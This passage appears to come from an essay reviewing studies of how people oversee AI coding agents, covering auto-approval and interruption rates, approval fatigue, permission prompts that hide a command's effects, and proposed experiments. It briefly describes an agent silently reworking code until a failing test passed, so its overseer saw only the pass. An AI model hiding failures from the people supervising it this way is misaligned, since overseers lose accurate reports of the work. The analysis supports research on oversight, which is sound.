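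Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) supports a kinder interpretation. New users let Claude Code run without manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and by their 750th session people did so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops. Anthropic concludes that people move from approving each step to stepping in when necessary, and that good oversight means "being in a position to intervene when it matters".

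An engineer in Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes running three or four sessions at once and checking in when he needs to, but going back to approving each step when the agent's work affects other teams. Someone who chooses when to pay attention this way could oversee the agent better than someone who approves hundreds of requests without reading them.

We can't tell from the interruption figures how many people are like him. People supplied missing technical information or corrections in only 32% of interruptions. Another 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and some happened because people already had all the help they needed. Experienced users may also give the agent harder jobs, which would give them more reasons to interrupt. People who used the product 750 times probably already differed from newcomers when they started.

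Each interpretation could be right about different people, or about the same person at different times of day. Neither is very reassuring when a person and an agent share a folder. The engineer's method works if he notices when he is needed, but the programmer in the shop had no sign of being needed at 10:15, when the agent added the 60-second wait to the checkout code.

### Which signals got through

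The visible failures in the Python tasks worked partly because nobody could ignore them. They also showed people what was wrong, so people didn't have to think of the right test. A green tick or passing check has the opposite effect, because it suggests there is nothing left to look for.

People also respond when an agent asks about something they have an opinion on. Anthropic reports that Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents but only 3% of individual permission requests. Some of those rejections may be a matter of taste, but a programmer can tell whether a plan is what they wanted, whereas they may have to work out what a command will do.

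*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents working on people's files. In 80 of them, users had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the request didn't include enough information for the user to decide, because it showed a command and not its effect on the files. A request to run a setup script looks routine, but the script can contain anything. In the shop, the programmer would almost certainly approve "Allow a change to the checkout code?" but might look more closely at "This makes the page wait 60 seconds, whatever the settings file says."

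Visible failures may help people catch later silent defects only briefly. In the Python study, people caught 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second group had only six people, so Dissanayake and colleagues treat the result as suggestive.

Failures also tend to show up late. In the 95 failed runs by teams of agents that Wang and colleagues studied, the first error typically came about a fifth of the way through, and it typically took another two-thirds of the run to become visible. By then, a person working in the same folder could have done a lot of work that relied on the mistake.

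A coding agent also removes many failures before anyone sees them. In the shop, the test that failed at 10:11 was the kind of signal that people respond to, but only the agent received it. The agent changed the code until the test passed, so the programmer would have seen only the pass. An agent could instead report each failure it worked around, but people probably wouldn't read a long list of them either.

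Reducing the number of problematic actions people encounter may be easier than improving how people respond to them. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) cites a comparison of ways to oversee agents that operate a computer, in which the oversight method had more effect on how many problematic actions people encountered than on how well they corrected them.

### Tests that would settle it

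None of these experiments varied the agent's speed, and most recorded whether people replied, approved or found a fault, but not what they knew about the state of the work. A better test would give everyone the same agent and the same job, and vary two things:

- **The agent's pace**, for example 6 changes a minute for some people and 30 for others.
- **The form of the report.** Some people would get a full log, some a permission request for each command, and some a short message whenever a change affects something they have worked on. Others would get no report at all.

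The people without a report would show how much someone learns just by looking at the files. As in the proposed comparison of shared, traded and separate work, the researchers would interrupt people with questions about the state of the files. They would also plant a few harmful changes among harmless but odd-looking ones, so that a person who refuses everything unusual would not look vigilant.

Defenders of reports would expect the short messages to keep people's answers accurate even at the faster pace, while critics would expect accuracy to fall with every form of report. If people kept approving requests while their answers got worse, that would be strong evidence of approval fatigue. If they ignored most messages but still knew the state of the work, they would be choosing sensibly what to read, as some players in Darmstadt may have done.

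Suppliers such as Anthropic could also search their own records for sessions in which the agent did serious damage, and count how often the person interrupted before the damage and how often only afterwards. If experienced users interrupt earlier than newcomers on similar jobs, they are watching for trouble. If they mostly interrupt afterwards, their extra interruptions mean only that they have more to clean up.
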